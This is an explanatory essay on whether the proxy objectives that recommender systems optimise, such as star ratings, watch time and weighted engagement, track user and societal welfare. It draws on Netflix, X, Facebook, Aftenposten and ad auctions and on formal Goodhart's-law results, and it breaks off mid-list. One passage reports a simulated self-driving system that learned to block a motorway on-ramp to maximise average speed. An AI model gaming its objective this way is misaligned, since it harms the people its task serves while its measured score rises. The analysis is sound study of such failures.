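# Proxy Objectives in Recommender Systems: Do They Track User and Societal Welfare?

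## What is a proxy objective, and what is it meant to stand for?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a collection too large to look through. Social media feeds, video and music services, news aggregators and online shops all use them. Netflix members in the United States could choose from about 7,000 titles in October 2025, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) estimates that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that members watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026 and that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing.

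A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of a goal it cannot measure directly. Stray (2020) explains in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* that optimisation algorithms use a function to give every candidate solution a single number, then search for the candidate with the highest number. Server logs don't record how much good a video did the person who watched it, so engineers build the function from the clicks, minutes watched and purchases that the logs do record.

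### The Netflix Prize

The best-known proxy in the field's history is the star rating. On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-mail company, released a large set of customer data and offered a million dollars for a model that could predict customers' star ratings of films 10% better than Cinematch, its own system (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012). Error was measured by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars. In *Big & Personal* (2013), Amatriain, then at Netflix, calls this prediction task a "proxy question", easier to evaluate than the company's actual goal of better recommendations.

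The contest produced more accurate predictions. After a year and more than 2,000 hours of work, the leading team had achieved an 8.43% improvement by blending 107 algorithms. Netflix put two of the algorithms into production. The better one had an error of 0.8914 stars on its own, and blending it with the other lowered the error to 0.88, a difference of about a hundredth of a star. Two years later, a blend of hundreds of models won the grand prize. Netflix tested some of the new methods from the winning blend and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

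That decision shows only that the last gains in accuracy were expensive. A better reason to call star prediction a poor proxy is that it ignores which films a customer is likely to choose and what suits them at the time. Root mean squared error counts a mistake about a film the customer would never pick as heavily as a mistake about the film at the top of the screen, and a film someone would rate five stars may still be the wrong one when they are tired. Once Netflix moved to streaming, it could see what people played, on which device, and when they stopped watching. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that these data offered much better ways to help people find something to watch than a high predicted rating. Netflix later replaced the stars on its screens with thumbs up and thumbs down, according to the newsletter Normcore Tech.

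Researchers were slower to change. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, reviewed 117 papers on recommenders from two AI conference series in 2018 and 2019 and found that over 92% relied entirely on offline experiments, which test predictions against past data. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, criticize much the same practice five years later.

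This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that once people start aiming at a measure, it stops being a good measure. That general form of the law is Strathern's. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart's own observation concerned monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The Netflix Prize fits the law only loosely. Its proxy was too narrow from the start, but contestants could not corrupt the ratings, because they were predicting ones that customers had already given. A live recommender is more exposed because it changes what people see, and therefore the behaviour it goes on to measure.

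### Four roles that a metric can play

"Netflix optimises for viewing time" could mean several things, and arguments about proxies often go wrong by switching between these meanings. Three terms need defining first. Engagement means actions on single items, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Retention means whether users keep coming back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) scores it as one if the user takes any action within a set window after a given moment, and zero otherwise. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes.

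The table separates the roles, using a current Netflix ranker as the example. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranker, which is built on a large language model, reads a member's viewing history as text, and scores the whole catalogue.

| Role | What it does | In GenRec |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | The quantity a model estimates for a person and an item | Which titles the member will play at length or react to strongly |
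| Ranking score | The number that puts items in order | A score for each title, from training that gives extra weight to engagement associated with members returning |
| Launch metric | The outcome that decides whether a change goes live | A "core online metric", compared in a four-week A/B test |
| Goal | What the other three are for | Long-term member satisfaction |

The simplest systems rank items directly by the outcome they predict. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), it is common in the industry to predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then show the items with the highest chance. Larger platforms combine several predictions into one score, using formulas described in the next section.

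A model can predict better while improving the launch metric little or not at all. On past data, GenRec ranked the titles that members went on to play about 1.6% better than the old system did. It raised the core online metric by 0.006%. Both changes were positive, but the percentages are on different scales, so their ratio means little. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, report that models with better offline scores often show no gain or a loss in A/B tests, and attribute this to a training reward that does not fully match long-term satisfaction.

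Even the launch metric tends to be a proxy for another proxy. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wanted to judge changes by retention, but Netflix already kept so many of its members that only a very large improvement would raise retention by 0.1%. They therefore also used viewing time, which correlates strongly with retention. However, Netflix saw more changes that raised overall viewing without detectably moving retention than changes that raised both.

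Gomez-Uribe and Hunt connect retention to the goal by argument rather than measurement. They thought that maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got, because Netflix's revenue at the time came only from subscriptions, which members could cancel easily. This is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a service that sells advertising, where revenue can grow with attention whether or not users' time was well spent. Subscribers may also keep paying for something they wish they used less.

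YouTube once treated its launch metric as the goal itself. Stray quotes Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering, on his 2011 campaign to replace video views with watch time: "By definition, viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video" than all of a one-minute one. If this is true by definition, no evidence could reveal a gap between watch time and happiness. YouTube later abandoned that definition and began using satisfaction surveys around 2015. Google later wrote that a user who watches for longer is not necessarily having a positive experience.

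### What would count as good for the user

Suppose a woman opens a video app at 11 p.m., intending to watch one clip, and stops at 1:30 a.m. after watching thirty. The app logs 150 minutes of watch time. Whether the night went well for her depends on which account of well-being we use, and there are at least four.

One account of welfare is based on how the time felt to the user, who may have laughed for an hour and then gone numb. Psychologists usually study individual well-being as an experiential state, Stray notes, and even one survey question (how satisfied a person is with life as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 10) provides a good deal of information. But the answer covers a whole life, so one late night would hardly affect it.

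The most favourable interpretation is revealed preference, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests that they want. The viewer had thirty chances to stop and took none, which suggests that she wanted to keep watching. This account is attractive because the evidence is plentiful and nobody else's taste overrides hers. Aridor and colleagues rely on it in analysing an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. Their key test of whether better targeting serves users is whether total plays rise, and they did. But their own model gives a reason for caution. It gives each title a true utility *U*, sets the value of doing something else at zero, and adds a bonus *b* to whatever the system recommends, because a recommendation saves searching. The viewer plays the recommended title if *U + b* is above zero and no other title scores higher. Suppose she plays a title with *U* = −1 and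 *b* = 2. She has gained if *b* stands for effort she was spared, but if it stands for the pull of the next thumbnail, she has watched something that was worse for her than going to sleep. The play data are the same in both cases. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) make the same objection more plainly, saying that people watch addictive videos out of temptation and reply to posts because the posts make them angry.

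Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. At eleven o'clock, she would have said she wanted one clip. A more demanding version is her judgement after reflection and with the facts in front of her, perhaps the next morning with her viewing history on the screen. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) favour such judgements in *What are you optimizing for?* and point out that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, however, say that customers ask for as much choice as possible when what works is a few compelling options, simply presented. This is a fair warning about asking people to design a product, but it is close to circular as an argument about welfare, because "works" here means that engagement or retention went up.

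The last account holds that some things, such as health, friendship and being well informed, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or chooses them. The two hours of sleep she lost count against the evening, but six of the thirty clips may have explained a vote coming up in her city, which would count in its favour. Governments already measure goods of this kind. The OECD's Better Life Index, which Stray suggests as a model, includes life expectancy, student skills and time for leisure and personal care. The difficulty is deciding who should choose which goods count. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) object that in current practice designers decide what is good and involve users mainly by observing their behaviour.

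So the same 150 minutes can be a success, a mild pleasure, a regret, or time spent on civics that wasn't worth the lost sleep. Retention also goes up if she opens the app again the next night.

### What would count as good for society

Societal welfare includes the good and harm done to everyone affected. It is a weighted sum, *W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, where each *u* is one person's welfare, under whichever account above one accepts, and each *w* is how much that person's welfare counts.

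Setting every weight to one gives the plain total, but even this is harder to serve than a single user's interest because the parties want different things. In a hotel-booking example from Jannach and Bauer, the traveller wants an acceptable price near the city centre, the hotel chain wants to fill hotels with spare rooms, and the booking site earns a commission that gives it a reason to favour more expensive listings.

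Every metric that a platform computes from its own users' behaviour leaves out non-users, which amounts to setting their weights to zero. Stray and colleagues mention recommendations that affect non-users, such as driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods and product recommendations that lead to environmental harm. Ekstrand and colleagues add the people whom content is about, such as a community described in a news article. In the example of the woman with the phone, the non-users affected may include colleagues who cover for her in the morning.

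A measure of total welfare can take distribution into account by giving some people's welfare more weight than others'. If a change makes nine people better off by 2 units each and a tenth worse off by 10, the unweighted total rises by 8. But if the tenth person was badly off to begin with and her welfare is counted double for that reason, the total falls by 2. A/B tests normally report an average over users, which weights everyone equally by default, without any argument for doing so.

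### Three grades of tracking

Even after a target is fixed, the claim that a proxy tracks welfare can be weak or very strong. Tracking across items holds when items that score higher on the proxy also tend to do more good under the current ranking. Tracking across changes holds when changes to the ranking that raise the proxy also raise welfare. Tracking at the maximum holds when the ranking with the highest attainable proxy brings welfare close to its own highest attainable level. A platform can check tracking across items with logs and a survey, and tracking across changes with experiments that include a measure of welfare. It cannot observe welfare at the proxy's maximum until it reaches that maximum.

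A made-up feed shows how far apart these are. It has 100 slots and three kinds of video, and watch time is the proxy.

| Kind of video | Slots today | Minutes watched per slot | Value to the viewer per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Good | 48 | 10 | 5 |
| Compulsive | 2 | 30 | −3 |

Across today's slots the correlation between minutes and value is 0.45, which would look respectable in a validation study. Now let engineers swap dull videos for good ones. Each swap adds 8 minutes and 4 units of value, and after fifty swaps the average value per slot has gone from 2.84 to 4.84. Fifty tests in a row have confirmed the proxy. The next change that raises watch time swaps a good video for a compulsive one: 20 more minutes, 8 fewer units of value. If the compulsive videos hold their grip however many of them there are, the ranking that maximises watch time contains nothing else,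 and its average value is −3, far below where the feed began. (Nothing guarantees such a kindly order, either. Swapping a dull video for a compulsive one gains 28 minutes straight away.)

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found this pattern in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true aim at first, but maximising it left the true aim worse off than before. In one setting, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate well under ordinary human driving. A system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still. The score for commuting time fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. None of the five settings is a recommender,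 and several were already known examples of this failure, so the results show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often.

A positive correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but optimising a proxy does not always become harmful either (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on what produces very high proxy values. Further optimisation keeps helping if those values come mostly from items that really are very good, but it becomes useless and can then do damage if they come mostly from error in the proxy.

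Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the true aim is certain to improve when the gain in the proxy outweighs a penalty that grows with the distance between the new behaviour and the behaviour under which the correlation was measured. Small steps are therefore safer than large ones, but they add up. Goodrow recalled that YouTube's engineers looked for changes that would raise watch time by as little as 0.2% and found around 150 such changes in 2016 alone. If each added 0.2%, together they would compound to about a third more watch time in a year.

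## How do news, product and advertising feeds turn predictions into a ranking?

A large feed cannot run its most accurate model on every item each time somebody opens the app. Most feeds therefore gather candidates, predict what the user would do with each one, combine the predictions into a score, and adjust the scores for quality, variety and the platform's own rules. These steps are easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because it has published the code of its For You feed and, since August 2026, the weights inside it.

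### From candidates to a score

The notes to X's May 2026 code describe two main sources of candidate posts. Thunder supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix finds posts from everywhere else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, reports that a few thousand posts enter, 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown. The other 15 are spares in case late safety checks remove some posts. Gathering candidates gets less attention than scoring, but it determines which posts can be ranked.

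Phoenix then estimates how likely the user is to take each of dozens of actions on each candidate post, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, copying its link, following or muting its author, or reporting it. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that the best predictors are often how frequently this user has engaged with similar posts and how frequently other people have engaged with this one. Elaborate models help most with new kinds of content, which have little engagement history.

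The third step is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability that this user takes a particular action on this post, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Cunningham describes a weighted average like this as the core of ranking on most social platforms, and believes the same is true of almost every service with personalised recommendations, including YouTube, Netflix and Amazon.

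Suppose only likes and replies count, and two posts compete for the top of the screen.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if replies are weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Post A ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight, but post B ranks first by a wide margin when replies have a weight of 5. The order flips when a reply counts for one and a half likes. The posts and the user are the same in both columns, and a better model would not settle which column to use. Someone at the company has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, so the weights express the platform's judgment of what is valuable.

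Prediction errors can change the effective weights in a ranking. If the model predicts twice the true probability of a reply for every post, the feed ranks posts as though replies had twice the weight engineers assigned.

### Twitter's weights in 2023 and X's since

Twitter released its ranking formula in March 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls it the first that a major platform had published. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* lists the formula's ten predicted actions and their weights. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75, the largest positive weight. Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to something there counted 12. Clicking into the conversation and liking or replying there counted 11, and staying in it for at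 least two minutes counted 10. Watching half of a video counted 0.005. Muting, blocking and asking to see less were combined into one action with a weight of −74, and a report counted −369.

The Knight First Amendment Institute liked that this list gave negative feedback a high weight, because users who made the effort to give it could improve their feeds. It also liked that the formula did not seem to include a prediction of whether someone would pause over a post, since that would have rewarded posts that people stare at but don't want to endorse.

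X later published new code. An earlier 2026 release seemed to leave out the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, but X released them in August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, as expecting people to be "fairly shocked" at how much the company was releasing. Antipov (2026) has the fullest list of weights, in the Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The newest figures are in Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a release from around the start of December.

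| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, around 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | no separate term | 20 | 20 |
| Send by direct message | no term | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | no term | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | as above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
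| Block the author | as above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The August code also included a term for predicted viewing time, the kind of term whose absence the Knight First Amendment Institute had welcomed. Each predicted second of looking at a post adds 0.004 to its score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with 100% probability.

X's weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. Soon after the August release, people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to affect the score noticeably. If a post has a 0.05 chance of a like and a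 chance of a report a thousand times smaller, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to its score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

X is right about the counts, but the 468 still matters. If nothing else differs, a system that maximises this sum will, over millions of choices, give up as many as 467 expected likes to avoid one expected report. The weights determine how the system trades one action against another, even if the engineers picked them to compensate for rarity.

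What outsiders cannot read off the list is which action matters most to the order of a real feed. Social Media Today, summarising a Business Insider analysis, describes the algorithm as focused primarily on driving shares, since copying a link has the largest positive weight. That doesn't follow. A term moves a ranking only as far as its prediction differs from one candidate to the next. If the chance of a copied link runs from 0.0001 to 0.0011 across the candidates, a weight of 20 shifts scores by 0.02 at most. Likes running from 0.01 to 0.11 would shift them by 0.05, with a fortieth of the weight. (These ranges are invented. The real ones would settle the matter, and the weights alone don't.)

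Changes in the weights are also easy to misread, because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Mick reports that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, and its weight has grown by 29% since August. But the weight on likes grew by 42%, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. Relative to copied links, whose weight did not change, the penalty rose.

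Engineers seem to have set this penalty by adjusting it and watching the results, rather than by working out how bad it is for users to see something they don't care about. The weight went from −43.2 to −47.52, then to −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes made the penalty exactly 10% larger, and the last made it almost exactly 5% larger.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the platform's ranking once favoured replies but said it no longer did, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. The published figures partly support his claim. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026, but a reply between people who follow each other still counted 40 times as much.

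Any positive weight on an action gives people who post a reason to try to prompt that action. In November, X added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. X describes the reply label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick could not confirm that the labels already affect scores, because the public code omits the last switch. The same thread ends with a long list, for people who want more reach, of what raises or lowers a post's ranking.

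### After the sum

The weighted sum scores each post independently, so eight excellent posts from one author would all score well, even though a feed made of them would be tedious. X therefore adjusts the scores afterwards. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, with later posts falling towards a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

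These multipliers can reverse the order set by the sum. With X's August weights for likes and ordinary replies, post A from the example scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.27. If B comes from an account the user doesn't follow and is that author's third post in the batch, its score drops to 0.27 × 0.75 × 0.4375, or about 0.089, and A ranks first.

A separate step then penalises posts that are too similar to others in the selection. Under the August settings, X could also help newcomers by moving one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Other rules remove posts entirely, including duplicates, suspected spam, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked accounts. Some of these rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

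Other platforms make similar corrections, many of them to improve quality. Facebook has demoted posts that beg for engagement, links to pages stuffed with advertisements, and headlines that exaggerate or withhold the main fact, as Cunningham describes. YouTube has demoted sensationalist tabloid material and promoted sources it considers authoritative. Cunningham counts hundreds of such tweaks in a typical ranking function. These tweaks are value judgements as much as the weights are, but they are harder to see because no single formula contains them.

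### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

When Twitter's formula came out, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, said its emphasis on replies was "very similar to MSI", or meaningful social interactions (quoted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics). Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around this measure in January 2018, and its weights became public in 2021 through internal documents.

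The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) lists the points Facebook gave each type of interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points according to how close the person interacting was to the person who posted, so a comment from a friend counted for more than one from a stranger.

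Facebook's stated reason was user welfare. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that research linked interacting with people one cares about to well-being, while passively reading or watching might not do as much good. Hagey and Horwitz also found a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Both reasons could support the same weights. But the welfare argument was about exchanges between friends, and Facebook gave points to anything that looked like an exchange, including a furious comment, which was worth 30 likes if it was long enough.

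Facebook revised the emoji weights several times. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post*'s *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that the angry face fell from five times the value of a like to four times in 2018, then to one and a half, and finally to zero in September 2020. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. When Facebook cut the weight to zero, it raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. The angry face lost all its weight in about three years, though its meaning to users presumably changed much less.

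### A newspaper's front page

Newspapers that rank stories by software face the same choice of weights, but they have the advantage of employing people whose job is to judge what matters. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner et al., 2026) describes how this works at Aftenposten, Norway's largest national newspaper.

Editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four more further down. They also choose the pool of articles from which software fills the rest, which can be up to 90% of the page. The software gives each article three marks from 0 to 100. The popularity mark depends on recent clicks. The recency mark combines the time of publication with a news value that journalists assign when they publish. The performance mark depends on the click-through rate, meaning the share of people who click on the article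 after seeing it on the front page. The formula is

score = 0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

This is a weighted sum like X's, but it adds up marks for the article instead of probabilities for one reader, so everyone gets the same order. In a test that began in November 2023, Aftenposten added a fourth mark for how well an article matches a subscriber's reading over the previous 21 days. The weights became 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20.

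Suppose a story about interest rates scores 72.5 on the old formula and a theatre review scores 62.5. If a subscriber's personal marks are 20 for the story and 90 for the review, the new scores are 62 and 68, and the review moves ahead. The old score now counts for 80%, and the personal mark can shift the gap between two articles by at most 20 points, so an article that trailed by more than 25 points before can't overtake the other. A team of data, product and newsroom staff set the weights by hand, partly to keep important news from disappearing for people who don't usually read that kind of story.

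Even so, clicks determine three quarters of the original formula, since popularity and performance are both based on them. The newspaper's stated mission is to strengthen democracy and freedom of speech. The ranking has no separate term for that mission, but reflects it through the stories editors place by hand, the pool, and the news value included in the recency mark.

The test covered about 58,000 subscribers over 34 days. Click-through rates rose with personalisation, mainly because readers scrolled past 12% fewer articles (563,000 against 641,000). The number of clicks was almost the same, about 339,000 with personalisation and 336,000 without. Holzleitner and colleagues interpret this as readers finding what they wanted with less effort, which is plausible for a newspaper that relies on subscriptions. The same result might have counted as a loss for a feed paid per advertisement.

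### Products and advertisements

Shops can use the same arithmetic with money as the weight. The chance that a shopper buys a product is the chance that they click on it times the chance that they buy it after clicking. A shop can rank products by this number to maximize the number of sales, or first multiply it by the margin, the amount the shop keeps from each sale, to maximize profit.

An online store might have two pairs of headphones to rank, one with a 4% chance of selling and a $5 margin, the other with a 2.5% chance and a $12 margin. The first pair ranks higher by predicted purchase, but the second ranks higher by expected profit because it earns an average of 30 cents per showing, against 20 for the first. The shopper sees a list of "recommended" headphones either way. The hotel-booking site in Jannach and Bauer's example has the same incentive to rank by profit.

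In advertising, the platform leaves the main weight to the advertisers. Each one bids an amount for an action, usually a click, and pays only when the action happens. The platform then ranks by

score = bid × predicted probability of the action + quality term

Leaving quality aside, an ad with a $0.50 bid per click and a 5% chance of being clicked ranks above one with a $2 bid and a 1% chance. The first scores 2.5 cents per showing and the second scores 2 cents.

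In this example, the platform earns about four times as much by ranking ads on bid times predicted click rate as it would by ranking on bid alone. In the kind of auction that search engines made standard, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. The winner here bid 50 cents but pays 40, because 40 cents times its 5% click rate equals the loser's 2 cents ($2 times 1%). The platform can therefore expect 2 cents each time it shows the ad. If it had ranked by bid alone, the $2 advertiser would have won and paid just over 50 cents per click, but only 1% of showings would have led to a click, so the platform would have earned about half a cent per showing.

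The quality term accounts for the viewer's experience of the ad. Meta's published description of its auction has this form, and its quality estimate uses signs such as people hiding an ad. If the platform deducts 0.8 cents from the first ad's score because viewers often hide it, the score falls to 1.7 and the second ad wins. The platform decides how much to deduct for annoying viewers. Click predictions also reflect what viewers want to some extent, since people seldom click on things that don't interest them, though they do click on misleading offers.

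Advertisements can also affect the order of the posts around them. By default, after ranking posts, X's software sorts them by whether they are suitable to appear beside an ad, and can then move ordinary posts so that ads appear beside suitable ones. The final order therefore depends partly on advertisers' interests as well as on predictions about the user.

### Why rank by engagement if the aim is retention?

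People who leave a service stop seeing its advertisements and eventually cancel their subscriptions. Cunningham reports that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to get it. As evidence, he points out that most publicly traded platforms report their number of active users every quarter, but he knows of none that reports total engagement.

Retention is hard to put into the ranking formula. A user may see hundreds of posts in a day, and nobody can observe how much any one of them affected whether the user came back the next day. Cunningham notes that a post's effect on retention can only be inferred from experiments, whereas a like arrives within seconds and is tied to a single post. Companies therefore give many teams targets for short-term engagement, which they can measure.

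Ranking by engagement does seem to improve retention, at least compared with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Cunningham estimates that over the long run it raises daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10%. In Meta's three-month experiments in 2020, switching people to chronological feeds cut their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. The reported results did not include active users, and neither did those of a 2018 Facebook test he describes, so his retention estimate rests more on his knowledge of the industry than on published results. A chronological feed is also an easy baseline to beat, and beating it doesn't show whether a different set of weights would retain more people than the current one.

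When engagement and retention have visibly conflicted, companies have often chosen retention. YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time lowered clicks at first and raised retention later. Facebook penalized bait and misleading headlines even though these posts drew plenty of engagement, and in most cases experiments confirmed that the penalties improved long-term retention. Aftenposten makes the usual assumption that subscribers who read more are less likely to cancel, but its 34-day test did not measure cancellations.

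Platforms usually put retention first, but they also reduce nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics, even though this often lowers retention, according to Cunningham. They do so because some of their decision-makers think it wrong to spread such material, and because advertisers, app stores and regulators object to it. He estimates that platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderating content, while the effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less.

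## Why can maximising engagement leave users worse off?

A feed can leave a user worse off than a different feed would have, or worse off than no feed at all. Most theoretical models of engagement show only the first kind of harm, which still matters when people spend hours a week on a service. The causes differ between models and include random error in the measure, weak self-control and dishonest publishers. In one model, engagement misleads the platform even though its only goal is to make users happy.

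### What a weak correlation buys

Suppose that engagement and value to the user both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, across the items a platform could show. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let the correlation between them be 0.3. The platform shows the most engaging of 1,000 items. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution:

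expected largest ≈ (0.2069 × ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴

Suppose a recommender picks the most engaging of 1,000 independent items, and engagement and value to the user are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. On average, the engagement of the chosen item is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Each extra standard deviation of engagement predicts 0.3 standard deviations of value, so the expected value of that item is 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97, standard deviations above the mean.

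Ranking by engagement does better than picking at random, which has an expected value of zero. But the most valuable of the 1,000 items would have an expected value of 3.24, so ranking by engagement achieves only 30% of the possible value. About 16% of the time, the most engaging item is worth less than the average item in the pool. A larger catalogue helps a little. With a million items, the most engaging item's expected engagement rises to 4.87 and its expected value to 1.46.

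Among the most engaging 0.1% of items, the correlation between engagement and value is only about 0.08, because those items barely differ in engagement. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove that in the jointly normal case this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, even while expected value keeps rising. They call this outcome benign. A platform that checked the correlation only among posts it had already shown could wrongly conclude that engagement was useless as a proxy.

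All of this assumes that the same linear relation between engagement and value holds for extreme items as for ordinary ones. That assumption was false in the made-up feed with compulsive videos. If engagement and value have a correlation of −0.3, the most engaging of 1,000 items has an expected value of −0.97.

### Why heavy-tailed errors can erase the gain

We can model engagement as value to the user plus an error, which covers everything that draws clicks without doing the user any good. If the error is normally distributed, very high engagement usually reflects some value and some error. A heavy-tailed error takes extreme values far more often than a normal one, though still rarely.

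For example, suppose values still follow the bell curve, but one item in ten has an error of at least 1, one in 100 at least 10, and one in 1,000 at least 100, regardless of value. In a pool of ten items, errors and values are of similar size, so the most engaging item is probably fairly good. In a pool of 1,000, the largest error is typically over 100, and half the time it is at least twice the next largest. Values differ by only about 6 points from the worst item to the best, so the most engaging item is almost always the one with the largest error, and its expected value falls back towards zero.

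In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about selecting items by a score that equals their true value plus an error. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the expected value of items that score above a threshold returns to the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, expected value keeps rising for as long as better items exist.

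Errors that are independent of an item's value can make selection useless but not harmful, a distinction El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Selection does harm only if large errors fall mainly on bad items, as they would if videos held people's attention by endlessly postponing the answer they promised. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, and in one setting of their model, items that score above 20 have an average value of about one four-hundredth of the pool's average.

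Light tails don't guarantee safety either if errors depend on value. Kwa and colleagues describe a pool in which the proxy measures very good and very bad items perfectly, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to ordinary items, meaning those within one standard deviation of average. A score of 8 could come from an item 8 standard deviations better than average, or from an ordinary item with an error of about four times its usual size. Ordinary items with lucky errors are vastly more common, so stricter selection finds more of them and never gets the expected value above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero. It should be 1, because ordinary items near the top of their range need slightly less luck, but selection stops paying either way.)

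Whether this applies to a real feed depends on the feed's errors. Kwa and colleagues tested only models that score chatbot answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. A feed that adds up predicted probabilities has some protection, since a probability can't exceed 1. Under X's August weights, for instance, predicted likes can add at most 0.5 to a post's score. This limit rules out the unlimited errors in the theorem, but errors within it can still outweigh value, and the limit on watch time is much higher.

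### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even a perfect measure of engagement can be a poor guide to users' welfare. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that wants to maximise its users' welfare but can see only how long they stay. Each user has a reflective self, whose welfare counts as the user's, and an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen. A session goes as follows.

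1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how sessions tend to go.
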